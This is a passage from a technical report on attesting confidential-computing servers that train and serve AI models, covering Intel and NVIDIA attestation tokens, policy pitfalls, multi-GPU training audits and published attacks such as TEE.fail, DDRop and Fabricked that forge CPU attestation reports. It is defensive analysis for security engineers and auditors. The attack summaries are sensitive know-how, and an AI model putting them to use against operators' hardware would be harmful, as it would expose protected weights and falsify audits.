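Intel's token has one section for the CPU and one for the GPUs. The GPU section contains an overall result, `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, which is true in the sample. This result covers only the GPUs, but it is the closest the token comes to a final verdict. A program that checked only the signature, the expiry time and this field would release the model's key to a CVM whose processor lacks fixes for six published advisories.

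A signed token doesn't by itself show that the evidence met the customer's policy. By default, Intel issues a token either way and lists which policies matched and which didn't. A customer can set `PolicyMustMatch` so that Intel withholds the token unless every policy matches.

A platform with an "OutOfDate" status can still be acceptable. Intel lets customers write policies about firmware dates and individual advisories because hardware owners install updates on different schedules. A company might accept an outdated platform for a few weeks after an update comes out, or accept an advisory about a feature that its CVM doesn't use. But someone has to read the advisories and decide. In Intel's sample, the firmware level was 13 months old when Intel issued the token.

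The format by Kostal and colleagues includes a verdict for the whole server. Under their draft's all-or-nothing rule, a single untrusted or unbound component should stop the release of secrets. This suits a company whose weights will be on all the GPUs, since one bad GPU is enough to leak them. The draft leaves out partial trust, such as approving seven of eight GPUs. It also assumes that the GPUs don't share confidential data with one another, which is a serious restriction for training.

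The draft proposes setting the overall status to the lowest status of any part. If the CPU gets a warning and everything else is "affirming", the whole server gets a warning. This rule is sensible, though the draft still describes it as the "current preference" in a note to its editors. The rule can't correct a part's status that is too high to begin with. In the sample, the CPU part is "affirming" even though the CPU's status is "OutOfDate". The guest and the GPU are also "affirming", so the overall status is "affirming".

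The GPU part has a similar problem. The verifier sorts the GPU's measurements into those that match a reference value, those that conflict with one, and those that have none. The sample has no conflicts, but it lacks reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware microcode. The verifier therefore established only that nothing contradicted these measurements, not that they were good. Overlooking the fuses may be justified because legitimate repairs can change them, but the microcode runs on the GPU. The draft has no rule for how many missing reference values an "affirming" GPU may have.

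The sample names the policies behind each grade, such as `tdx-default-v1` for the CPU. A relying party should either read those policies before relying on the grades, or ignore the grades and apply its own rules to the detailed claims. One of NVIDIA's configuration profiles releases keys under an "affirming" policy for the CPU's firmware and the GPU's reference values, so who gets a key can depend on what "affirming" means.

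The sample's dates are also inconsistent, because the token becomes valid in December 2025 but has an issue time in October 2022. These dates are probably left over from editing, and the draft is an individual proposal that the IETF hasn't adopted. But developers often copy samples, and a program that measured the token's age from its issue time would get a different result from one that checked only the expiry time.

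### Writing the policy

Suppose the company in the opening case rents a TDX server with eight Blackwell GPUs. It could use this policy:

```
Release the key only if ALL of these hold:

Token
  signature is valid and comes from the chosen verifier
  verifier checked the evidence less than 5 minutes ago
  nonce in the CPU evidence = nonce the company sent

CPU and guest
  debug = off
  firmware status = "UpToDate"
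    OR (firmware date >= company's minimum
        AND company has accepted every listed advisory)
  launch measurement is on the approved list
  runtime registers = expected values for the company's image

GPUs
  number of different GPU identities = 8
  for each GPU:
    model = "GB100"
    debug = "disabled"
    secure boot = true
    measurement result = "success"
    certificates are valid, with no warning
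    driver and VBIOS versions are on the approved list

Binding
  CPU report data = expected hash of nonce, GPU evidence and key K
  GPUs in the token = GPUs in that evidence

If a value is missing or unknown, refuse.
```

On an AMD host, the company would require minimum versions of the Secure Processor's firmware and the microcode instead of checking the firmware status. It would check the virtual TPM's registers against expected values instead of checking the TDX runtime registers. It would also need to decide whether to accept a report signed with the cloud provider's key, which doesn't identify the processor.

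Intel's sample policies test every GPU in the token but never check how many there are. If the operator submits evidence for seven good GPUs and omits an eighth that is running in ordinary mode, all seven pass. The company should count distinct GPU identities, in case the same report appears more than once. It should also rely on the model field instead of NVIDIA's architecture check. *GPU Claims* defines that check as true for Ampere and Hopper, two older generations, yet it is also true for the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample.

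A policy needs to check that the measurement result is exactly "success". Intel and NVIDIA both use Rego, a policy language in which a bare field name passes unless its value is missing or false. A sample policy in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* names the measurement result without comparing it with "success", so a GPU whose result was "fail" would meet that condition. Rejecting only "fail" isn't safe either. *GPU Claims* lists "fail" as the negative value in the current format, but Intel's sample of a failed GPU has "comparison-fail".

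For the binding test, the guest has to send the company the GPU reports along with Intel's token. The token contains NVIDIA's conclusions about each GPU, but the hash in the CPU's report data covers the reports themselves. The format by Kostal and colleagues has an optional field where the verifier can include all the original evidence. An auditor should insist that the verifier use this field, because it allows a second verifier to repeat the check. NVIDIA warns that on servers with many GPUs, Trustee's tokens can exceed the limits on web request headers. It suggests turning off the tokens' detailed form, but this could remove claims that the policy needs.

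The right age limit for a token depends on how the company delivers the key. If it encrypts the key to K, an old token can't redirect the key to another machine, so the main risk is that the server has changed or a maker has revoked something since the token was issued. Eight hours is a long time to accept that risk when a new check takes seconds or minutes. If the company sends the key over an ordinary connection, it has more reason to keep the limit short.

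An expired token doesn't stop a running job. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and once the guest has the key, the company can't take it back. The company can keep some control by storing the key with its own broker, so the guest has to satisfy the policy again after every restart. CENSUS compares this with sealing a disk key in the virtual TPM, which lets the guest restart without a network connection but prevents the company from revoking the key from outside.

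## Attesting a training job across many GPUs and servers

A large training run uses many servers, each with its own CVM, GPUs and evidence. Suppose the company in the opening case wants to train its model on 1,024 rented GPUs, or an auditor wants to check a developer's claim about a run of that size. Either one needs evidence from every server and has to account for changes during the weeks the run lasts.

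### Counting the reports

Take 128 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Hopper's multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to a single CVM, so the cluster produces 128 CPU reports and 1,024 GPU reports. The GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link, through chips called NVSwitches, which sign reports of their own. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows four switches in an eight-GPU server, which adds 512 reports:

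128 + 1,024 + 512 = 1,664

Intel's verification service takes up to eight GPUs per request, so for 1,024 GPUs the company would get at least 128 tokens and have to combine them itself. The company should check that the tokens contain 1,024 different GPU identities. If an operator short of GPUs presented the same GPU from two servers, each token would still look complete.

A single bad report out of 1,664 invalidates the claim. In data-parallel training, the most common method, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, so one GPU in ordinary mode could leak all the weights. A missing report is as serious as a failed one, because the GPU that didn't send it could be in any state. The risk for the auditor is that one unattested server could send false results to all the others.

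Harmless failures also matter more at this scale. If each report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for a reason such as a timeout, and the failures are independent, the chance that all 1,664 pass is 0.999^1664, or about 19 percent. At 1 in 10,000 it is 85 percent. These rates are illustrative, and real failures would often happen together, since an outage at NVIDIA's verification service could stop every GPU check at once. An operator can drop a failing server and start with the other 127, provided those servers refuse to exchange data with it. The claim then covers 1,016 GPUs and is still complete.

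### Traffic between GPUs in one server

GPUs in a data-parallel run must all apply the same update to the model after each batch of data. Each GPU computes gradients, the adjustments to the model calculated from its own data, and the GPUs then add them together. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, ring all-reduce. Each GPU cuts its gradients into chunks and passes them to its neighbor in a ring. With n GPUs, it takes n − 1 steps to add up the chunks and another n − 1 to send the totals to every GPU, so eight GPUs need 14 steps. For larger models, the GPUs repeat the whole exchange many times per batch.

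On Hopper, all of this crosses NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA explains that NVLink and the switches would normally be outside the trust boundary, so a GPU would have to encrypt everything with its copy engines before sending it, which can slow some workloads. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, avoids this slowdown by treating NVLink as trusted and encrypting only the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs.

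A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read the NVLink data and calls this a deliberate tradeoff between performance and security. It says the attacker would need an analyzer for a proprietary link, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. None of these obstacles is cryptographic. TEE.fail showed that tapping a server's memory traffic is cheap, but tapping NVLink may be harder.

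Because the switches handle unencrypted data, a relying party needs to know that they are genuine and correctly configured. In NVIDIA's example, the verification tool creates one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. It checks both sets of reports and the layout of the connections, then sets the GPUs to their ready state. As in the CENSUS test, an outside party doesn't choose the GPU nonce, so it has to trust the CVM's software to ensure that the GPU reports are fresh. The tool's policies are also fixed, so a company with stricter rules would have to collect the evidence and apply those rules separately.

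Blackwell encrypts NVLink with dedicated hardware, but support arrived after the chips did. As of August 2025, Blackwell was still limited to one GPU per CVM (NVIDIA, 2025). A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't say whether Blackwell's switches need their own reports. If the encryption runs from one GPU to the other, a tampered switch could block traffic but not read it, and the number of reports in the example could fall to 1,152.

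The draft attestation format by Kostal and colleagues doesn't fit training on either generation, because it rules out sharing confidential data over NVLink. Ordinary distributed training breaks this rule with every batch, since the GPUs exchange gradients computed from the secret weights and data. In fully sharded training, which splits the model across GPUs to save memory, the weights also cross the link. A relying party therefore can't tell from an "affirming" result under the draft whether a training server protects its secrets. It also needs evidence that NVLink encryption is on, or has to accept the physical risk on Hopper.

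### Traffic between servers

Large clusters usually send data between servers with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the route gradients must take instead, from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the receiving server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. The sending GPU encrypts the gradients for the staging buffer, and the CVM decrypts and re-encrypts them for the network. The receiving server does the same in reverse.

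The encrypted path between CPU and GPU is slow. On a B200, the benchmark measured about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. Lee and colleagues put the gradients of models such as GPT-2 at up to 6 gigabytes. Moving 6 gigabytes between a GPU and its CPU takes 0.6 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 0.12 seconds at the unprotected rate. Data sent to another server makes this crossing twice, once at each end. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the company's Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to a whole rack. That would keep more of the traffic on NVLink, but 1,024 GPUs would still need 15 racks.

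TDISP could remove the detour if it covered both the GPU and the network card. Network cards carry only ciphertext today and don't need to be attested, but they would then have access to unencrypted data and would need attestation. With one card per GPU, this would add another 1,024 reports to the example.

Servers also must verify that the machine at the other end of a connection belongs to the job. Having each of the 128 servers check the evidence of the other 127 would take 16,256 checks. In C8s, the cluster system by Asad and colleagues, a central verification service running in its own CVM checks each new server's evidence. If the evidence passes, the service issues a certificate for a key generated on that server. Servers accept connections only from holders of these certificates, so an unattested machine can't join. The relying party has far less to check, but a flaw in the central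 service could admit any number of bad machines.

C8s also handles containers, the packaged programs that training code usually comes in. The server downloads them after launch, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them. When the whole server is one CVM, measured software compares each container's hash with a signed list and blocks any container that isn't on it. When each workload has its own CVM, the customer can build a public key into the measured configuration and sign the approved containers. In both cases, the CPU report proves which rule the server enforces, but the auditor has to look up which programs the rule allows.

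### What training costs in confidential mode

The B200 benchmark ran on one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight GPUs, using TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. Computation ran at the same speed, and all the extra training time came from encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Lee and colleagues had no NVIDIA driver that supported multi-GPU confidential training in one CVM, so they wrote their own encryption programs to imitate such a driver.

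| Model trained | GPUs | Encryption | Time compared with ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 B200 | NVIDIA's | 1.13 times |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 8 B200 | NVIDIA's | 1.24 times |
| 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 8 B200 | NVIDIA's | 1.11 times |
| Average of six smaller models | 4 | Emulated | 8.68 times |
| GPT-2 XL, default settings | 4 | Emulated | 41.6 times |
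| GPT-2 XL, larger transfers | 4 | Emulated | 3.03 times |

The emulated results are so much worse because every step of an all-reduce needs encryption and decryption in software. Lee and colleagues count 4 × k × (n − 1) of these operations per batch, where k is the number of all-reduces and n is the number of GPUs. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces removed most of the overhead. The GPT-2 models also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the communication.

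Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted and Blackwell encrypts it in hardware, so neither matches the emulation. Lee and colleagues checked their method against a real H100 and came within about 1.3 percent for the language models, but a test on a single GPU could not cover gradient exchange. Their figures are best treated as an estimate of the overhead software encryption would have added, and they help explain why NVIDIA left it out of Hopper's multi-GPU mode.

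For Blackwell, 11 to 13 percent is the better estimate of the overhead, as long as the job fits in one server and uses 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit version of the 41-billion-parameter model took longer than the 16-bit version even in ordinary mode, and the gap was wider in confidential mode. Neither study measured Hopper's actual multi-GPU mode or traffic between servers, so the overhead for the 128-server example is unknown and could be much higher.

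Inference, the use of a finished model, usually loses less:

| Model served | GPUs | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Tuned software, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200 | Tuned software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Tuned software, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Unmodified software | 34–39% |
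| Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | Tuned software, range of loads | 1–7.5% |
| Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 1 H100 | Frequent swapping between models | 31–41% |

The B300 figures are from NVIDIA, and the other Blackwell figures are from the B200 benchmark. The H100 result comes from Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), who report it in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* as 45 to 70 percent more throughput without confidential mode. They attribute the difference mainly to encryption while loading models onto the GPU. A training job loads its model only when it starts or restarts. Even at the slowest rate in the B200 benchmark, filling the GPU's 183 gigabytes of usable memory takes less than a minute, which hardly matters in a run that lasts weeks.

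### Attestation over weeks

A composite result describes a server only as it was when the evidence was collected, and Kostal and colleagues require full re-attestation after any change. Over several weeks, the operator of 128 servers may have to replace GPUs, restart machines and install updates, each of which makes part of the original evidence out of date.

| When the servers attest | What it can catch | What it misses |
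|---|---|---|
| Once, before the run | Wrong hardware, firmware or software at the start | Everything that changes later |
| At every restart | Replaced GPUs, a different software image, certificates revoked before the restart | Problems that arise while a server keeps running |
| At fixed intervals as well | New revocations, a GPU that has disappeared, new entries in the runtime registers | Changes that someone makes and reverses between checks, and break-ins that leave the measurements unchanged |

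Attesting once is not enough for a long run, because an operator could attest 128 good servers on the first day and replace one on the second. NVIDIA's release notes list regular attestation as good practice, although the company elsewhere treats it as a one-time event. Checking at every restart closes the largest gap and adds little work, because a restarted CVM has to pass the key broker's checks again anyway.

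Hopper's multi-GPU mode may force some CVM restarts. The GPU and driver give each encrypted message a different value, called an initialization vector, to keep the messages from repeating. NVIDIA warns that the application crashes when these values run out. The values are 96 bits long and would never run out if every bit counted messages, so presumably only some bits do. Switching to a new key would solve the problem, but this mode can't do that while the CVM is running, so NVIDIA tells users to restart the CVM. A company could schedule these restarts and attest the servers again each time.

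Periodic checks add limited evidence, because a GPU records its firmware measurements at startup and a new report mostly repeats the old ones under a new nonce. The new report does show that the GPU is still there, and it lets the verifier look for recent revocations. Checking all 1,664 reports every hour for 30 days means about 1.2 million checks, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 120 false alarms. If each one removed a server from the job, the whole run would stop each time, because the GPUs wait for one another at every all-reduce. A daily check at an unpredictable hour would produce about five false alarms a month and still make a planned swap risky for the operator.

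### What the reports prove about training

If all 1,664 reports pass and every restart has new evidence, the auditor knows which software started on which chips. If the measurements also cover the training container, the auditor knows which training code the CVMs loaded. The reports don't cover the data, the number of training steps or the resulting model. A developer could run the approved code on different data, or train one model on the attested cluster and present another as the result.

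The guest software has to fill this gap by keeping a record. One way is to divide the run into segments that each end with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. At the end of segment j, a lead CVM computes

Lⱼ = SHA384(Lⱼ₋₁ || P || Rⱼ || Dⱼ || Wⱼ₋₁ || Wⱼ)

where

- Lⱼ₋₁ is the log value from the previous segment,
- P is the hash of the training code and its settings,
- Rⱼ is the hash of the attestation results for every server in the segment,
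- Dⱼ is the hash of the data that the servers read, in order, and
- Wⱼ₋₁ and Wⱼ are the hashes of the checkpoints at the start and end.

Each server hashes the data it reads, and the lead CVM combines the 128 hashes into Dⱼ. The lead CVM then signs Lⱼ with a key whose public half is in its CPU report. On TDX, it can also add Lⱼ to a runtime register, so the processor's next report covers the log.

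The auditor recomputes the chain and checks that each segment begins with the checkpoint the previous one saved. The last hash must match the model the developer delivered. If a server was replaced in week three, Rⱼ changes from that segment on, and the auditor can ask for the new server's evidence.

The host can still interfere with this log, because it controls the disks and can restart the CVMs from an old checkpoint. The developer could then train several versions from that checkpoint and show the auditor only one, whose chain would look complete. To prevent this, the guest should send each Lⱼ to the auditor as soon as it is ready, so that a second branch would conflict with a value the auditor already holds. The reports support a claim about what this cluster did, but they can't rule out another run on hardware that never attested.

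A data hash identifies the bytes the servers read, so the developer can't substitute another dataset afterward, but it doesn't show whether those bytes match the developer's description. To check that, the auditor has to inspect the data, or have approved software inspect it inside a CVM and sign the result. The whole log depends on CPU attestation, because the GPUs sign nothing about the programs they run. Anyone who can forge the lead server's CPU report can put their own signing key in it and write a consistent log of a training run that never took place.

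## Attacks on the CPU and GPU halves and what they have in common

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least four ways to forge a CPU attestation report, two on Intel processors and two on AMD's. Some require a circuit board inside the server, and others need only control of the host's software and firmware. Nobody has published a way to forge a report from NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, but an attacker who can forge the CPU report has little need for one.

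### TEE.fail: listening to the memory bus

A server's main memory modules plug into slots, so someone with access to the machine can insert an interposer, a small circuit board that observes or alters the traffic between the processor and a module. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, Chuang and colleagues used an interposer that only observes. Their setup cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. It was also the first to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

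The attacker also has to control the host's operating system. The interposer monitors a single memory channel, but Intel requires a server to have at least 16 to use TDX, so the host's software has to move the target data onto the monitored channel.

On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Chuang and colleagues attacked the enclave that holds the provisioning certification key (PCK), on which attestation for both TDX and SGX depends. They needed to observe only one signing operation to recover a key. They used the PCK to forge the CPU reports that they paired with a borrowed GPU report.

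Chuang and colleagues also showed that protecting Intel's attestation programs would not be enough. In Secret, a blockchain network that runs on SGX, every node that validates transactions holds the same master key. Instead of extracting the PCK, they took one node's private key directly from its protected memory, which gave them the master key. A data-parallel training cluster has a similar weakness, since an interposer on one server could be enough to steal the weights.

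On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone watching the bus. They don't report extracting AMD's attestation key. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel's attestation keys are exposed because they are kept in main memory. AMD's Secure Processor signs reports itself, so on AMD the reports stayed genuine even though the CVM's secrets leaked.

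### DDRop: discarding writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an interposer that changes what the memory holds. Some of the same researchers had already done this on older DDR4 memory with Battering RAM, which broke SGX and SEV-SNP by redirecting protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). DDR5's command format rules out that method, so DDRop makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly.

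The parts for the DDRop board cost $159. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS needs one short visit to install the board and can do the rest through software. The TEE.fail setup had to slow the memory down, but DDRop runs at full speed, so checking the server's memory settings would not reveal it.

On TDX, the attack targets the tables that map a CVM's addresses to physical memory. Intel's TDX module keeps these tables encrypted and fills each new one with empty entries. If DDRop discards those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there earlier, and the attacker's own CVM can then reach any address in the server's memory. The attacker's options from there depend on which of TDX's two integrity modes the server uses.

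In the default mode, logical integrity, De Meulemeester and colleagues read another CVM's private memory. They also switched a victim CVM into debug mode by overwriting its settings. The settings are encrypted with a different key, so whatever the attacker writes decrypts to random noise, and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of setting the debug bit. The hypervisor can then copy the CVM's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings. A policy that rejects CVMs with debugging on doesn't catch this, because the victim's attestation status never changes.

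The stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks tampering with memory that belongs to another CVM's key, but attackers can still tamper with their own CVM. They can start one with a backdoor and replace its launch measurement with that of an approved image, and the TDX module will sign a valid report containing the false value. The runtime registers don't prevent this either, because the rogue guest can submit the same hashes in the same order as the approved software. The stricter mode therefore helps a CVM that is already running honestly, but not a company that is about to send a key to a server it has never used.

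In this attack, a genuine processor signs the false report with its own valid key, so the report identifies the real machine and Intel has no stolen key to revoke.

DDRop also interferes with CVMs on AMD, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect there as more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to have forged reports only for TDX. A simple software patch isn't feasible on either platform.

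### Fabricked and other flaws in AMD's design

An AMD server processor is made up of several chips, and a connection called the Infinity Fabric routes memory requests between them. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routing rules, even though AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, shows that altered firmware can misdirect the AMD Secure Processor's own writes to memory.

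They used this while the Secure Processor was setting up the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and who may access it. The processor's writes to the table never arrived, but SEV-SNP still reported a successful start. The hypervisor could then read and change CVM memory, turn on debugging after a CVM had passed attestation, and make a malicious image appear in attestation reports as an approved one. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware but does not need physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a success rate of 100 percent.

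AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and had firmware updates available when the researchers published it in April 2026. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5, and AMD's updates also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4. The Secure Processor still signs the forged reports with a key that depends on its real firmware version. A relying party can therefore reject them by requiring a minimum version, provided the fix raises a version number that appears in the report.

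*Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, corrupts the same table despite the fix for Fabricked, because it uses a separate flaw. It redirects both the Secure Processor's reads and its writes to a device the attacker controls, which was a graphics card in the tests, so the processor's checks succeed. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor, even with ciphertext hiding on. AMD's SEV firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, so some servers will stay exposed until their makers and operators pass on the update. A third attack, RMPocalypse, had corrupted the same table in October 2025, so a relying party shouldn't assume that Mior is the last.

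Three other results are also specific to AMD:

- **Skyfall** lets a hypervisor read parts of a CVM's state that remain in the processor's cache. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk encryption key, though they had modified the test CVM to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. AMD's microcode fix has the same August date, and *SKYFALL* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-40671.
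- **StackWarp** lets a hypervisor run its own code inside a CVM by shifting the CVM's stack pointer, which keeps track of where a program stores its working data. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025. The researchers also suggest turning off hyperthreading for CVMs with high integrity requirements.
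- **Key extraction on EPYC Milan**, AMD's Zen 3 server processor, is the closest AMD equivalent of the PCK theft, and it needs no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to obtain the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone who has this secret can derive the key for a newer firmware version than the chip is running, so a minimum-version rule no longer helps.

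AMD looks worse than Intel in this list partly because researchers can study it more easily. Schlüter and colleagues considered both makers but dropped Intel because its checks on the interconnect are proprietary and undocumented. They could examine AMD's because AMD publishes more documentation and open-source code. Software-only attacks on Intel exist too, and *Proof of Cloud* cites TDXdown and TDXploit as examples of what a malicious hypervisor can do to TDX.

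### Why both CPU makers are exposed to interposers

Fabricked and Mior depend on how AMD sets up one table. TEE.fail and DDRop depend on a choice that Intel and AMD both made about memory encryption. In simplified form, both encrypt a block of data as

C = E(K, a, P)

where

- K is the encryption key,
- a is the physical address of the block,
- P is the data, and
- C is the ciphertext stored in memory.

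Nothing in this formula changes over time, so if a CVM writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. TEE.fail exploits this determinism. A signing program reads values from a table in an order that depends on its secret key. The encryption hides the values, but the observer can recognize each one by its ciphertext and work out the key from the order of the reads.

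DDRop exploits the absence of freshness, the assurance that a block is the latest version. The processor doesn't record when it last wrote to an address, so it accepts old ciphertexts as well as new ones.

A value that changes with every write could solve both problems:

C = E(K, a, v, P)

Here v is a counter, and the processor has to keep its current value for each block somewhere an attacker can't roll it back. The PC version of SGX used encryption that varied with every write. It protected at most 512 megabytes, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Counters require more storage and checking as the amount of memory grows. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, a terabyte of data would need another 125 gigabytes for counters, and the processor would have to check them on every read. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons.

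A lower-overhead repair would mix a random number into each write and store it next to the data. Identical data would then look different each time, which would stop TEE.fail's comparison of ciphertexts. This repair wouldn't stop DDRop, because the old random number would stay in memory along with the old data.

Both repairs require a new encryption engine in the processor, not just a microcode update. As of 2026, *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

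### Which composite claims fail

On the CPU side, a composite attestation of a server supports three claims: that the report matches the running software, that the operator can't read an honest CVM's data, and that the attested GPU belongs to the attested CVM. The third claim depends on the first because current binding methods rely on measured guest software.

| Attack | CPU maker | Access needed | Report matches the software | Honest CVM's data is secret | GPU belongs to the CVM |
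|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel | Interposer, host software | Fails | Fails for keys in use | Fails |
| TEE.fail | AMD | Interposer, host software | Holds | Fails for keys in use | Holds |
| DDRop, default mode | Intel | Interposer, host software and firmware | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| DDRop, stricter mode | Intel | Interposer, host software and firmware | Fails | No break shown | Fails |
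| DDRop | AMD | Interposer, host software and firmware | No forgery shown | Limited effect | No break shown |
| Fabricked | AMD | Host software and firmware | Fails until patched | Fails until patched | Fails until patched |
| Mior | AMD | Host software and firmware, a PCIe device | Fails until patched | Fails until patched | Fails until patched |
| Skyfall | AMD | Hypervisor | Holds | Fails in part until patched | Holds |
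| StackWarp | AMD | Hypervisor | Fails after launch until patched | Fails until patched | Fails after launch until patched |
| Milan key extraction | AMD | Host software | Fails | Not the target | Fails |

In every row, the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's attestation report is correct. This gives the relying party only limited assurance. An attacker who can read the CVM's memory can also take the keys to the CVM's session with the GPU, so the data in the GPU is only as safe as the CPU's encryption.

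The attacks in the table also affect the company and the auditor differently. TEE.fail on AMD could expose the company's weights without falsifying any report, so it is less of a threat to an auditor who cares only about which code ran. Forged measurements harm both the company and the auditor.

### Why these boards do not reach the GPU's memory

NVIDIA's H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same sealed package as the processor. The package has no memory slots, and the wiring between the GPU and its memory never reaches the circuit board. An attacker therefore can't insert a board like DDRop's between the GPU and its memory, and would have to open the package without destroying the chip to reach the wiring.

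This protection is only physical. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, so anyone who tapped the wiring inside the package could read them directly, without comparing ciphertexts as TEE.fail does. The published interposer attacks don't show how hard it would be to tap that wiring, but they do show that one earlier estimate of the cost of a physical attack was too high by a factor of 170.

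The argument doesn't cover every GPU that a confidential server might contain. NVIDIA's sample configuration with AMD processors uses RTX PRO 6000 cards, which have GDDR7 memory in separate chips soldered to the card. There is still no slot for an interposer, but the connection between the GPU and its memory runs across the circuit board, so a relying party shouldn't assume that the argument holds for these cards as it does for an H100.

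### Rowhammer and side channels on GPUs

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits change in neighboring rows. In GPUHammer (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto did this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Changing a single bit was enough to ruin the accuracy of an image classifier. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which can repair single-bit changes.

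The GPUHammer result doesn't carry over directly to a confidential H100 or B200. HBM has a different physical layout from GDDR6, so an access pattern that works on one may not work on the other, and GPUHammer reports no bit flips on an A100, an older data center GPU with HBM. NVIDIA's data center GPUs also have error correction on by default. In addition, the attack requires the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, while confidential mode gives the GPU to one CVM and keeps the host from starting work on it.

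None of this proves that HBM is immune. A successful attack would mainly threaten the correctness of a computation, which matters more to an auditor than to a company guarding its weights. Changing bits in a model doesn't reveal the model or give the attacker NVIDIA's signing key.

Attacks through the GPU's caches also usually require the attacker to share the GPU with the victim. Even without sharing the GPU, the host can observe traffic between the CVM and the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that this traffic leaks information about commands and transfer sizes, but they found no leaks of weights or prompts. Encryption doesn't hide how much data passes through a staging buffer or when, so an operator of a chat service could probably tell when a model is answering and might be able to estimate the answer's length.

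Fewer attacks have been published on GPUs than on CPUs, perhaps partly because NVIDIA's mostly closed design is hard to study. Schlüter and colleagues gave up on Intel's interconnect for a similar reason. The shorter list is therefore weaker evidence that NVIDIA's design is secure than it would be for a design that outsiders could examine.

### The vendors' answer to physical attacks

Intel said that TEE.fail extends to its DDR5 platforms, which it listed as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, because its technical paper on SEV-SNP already excludes physical attacks. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

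This boundary largely determines which attacks get fixed. AMD tells customers not to trust the hypervisor or the motherboard firmware, so it issued patches for Fabricked and Mior, which violated its security guarantees. Neither company promised to stop an attacker with an interposer. *Proof of Cloud* specifies that memory encryption is meant to defeat a thief who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, but not someone who inserts hardware into a running server. TEE.fail only listens to the bus, but it is still outside that protection because it needs an interposer.

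Excluding physical attacks is consistent with the documents, and large cloud providers guard their buildings. But it fits less well with how the companies' customers use the technology. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the server. They also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as risks. When an auditor checks a developer's own data center, the developer is the potential attacker and has physical access to the hardware.

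### Checking where the machine is

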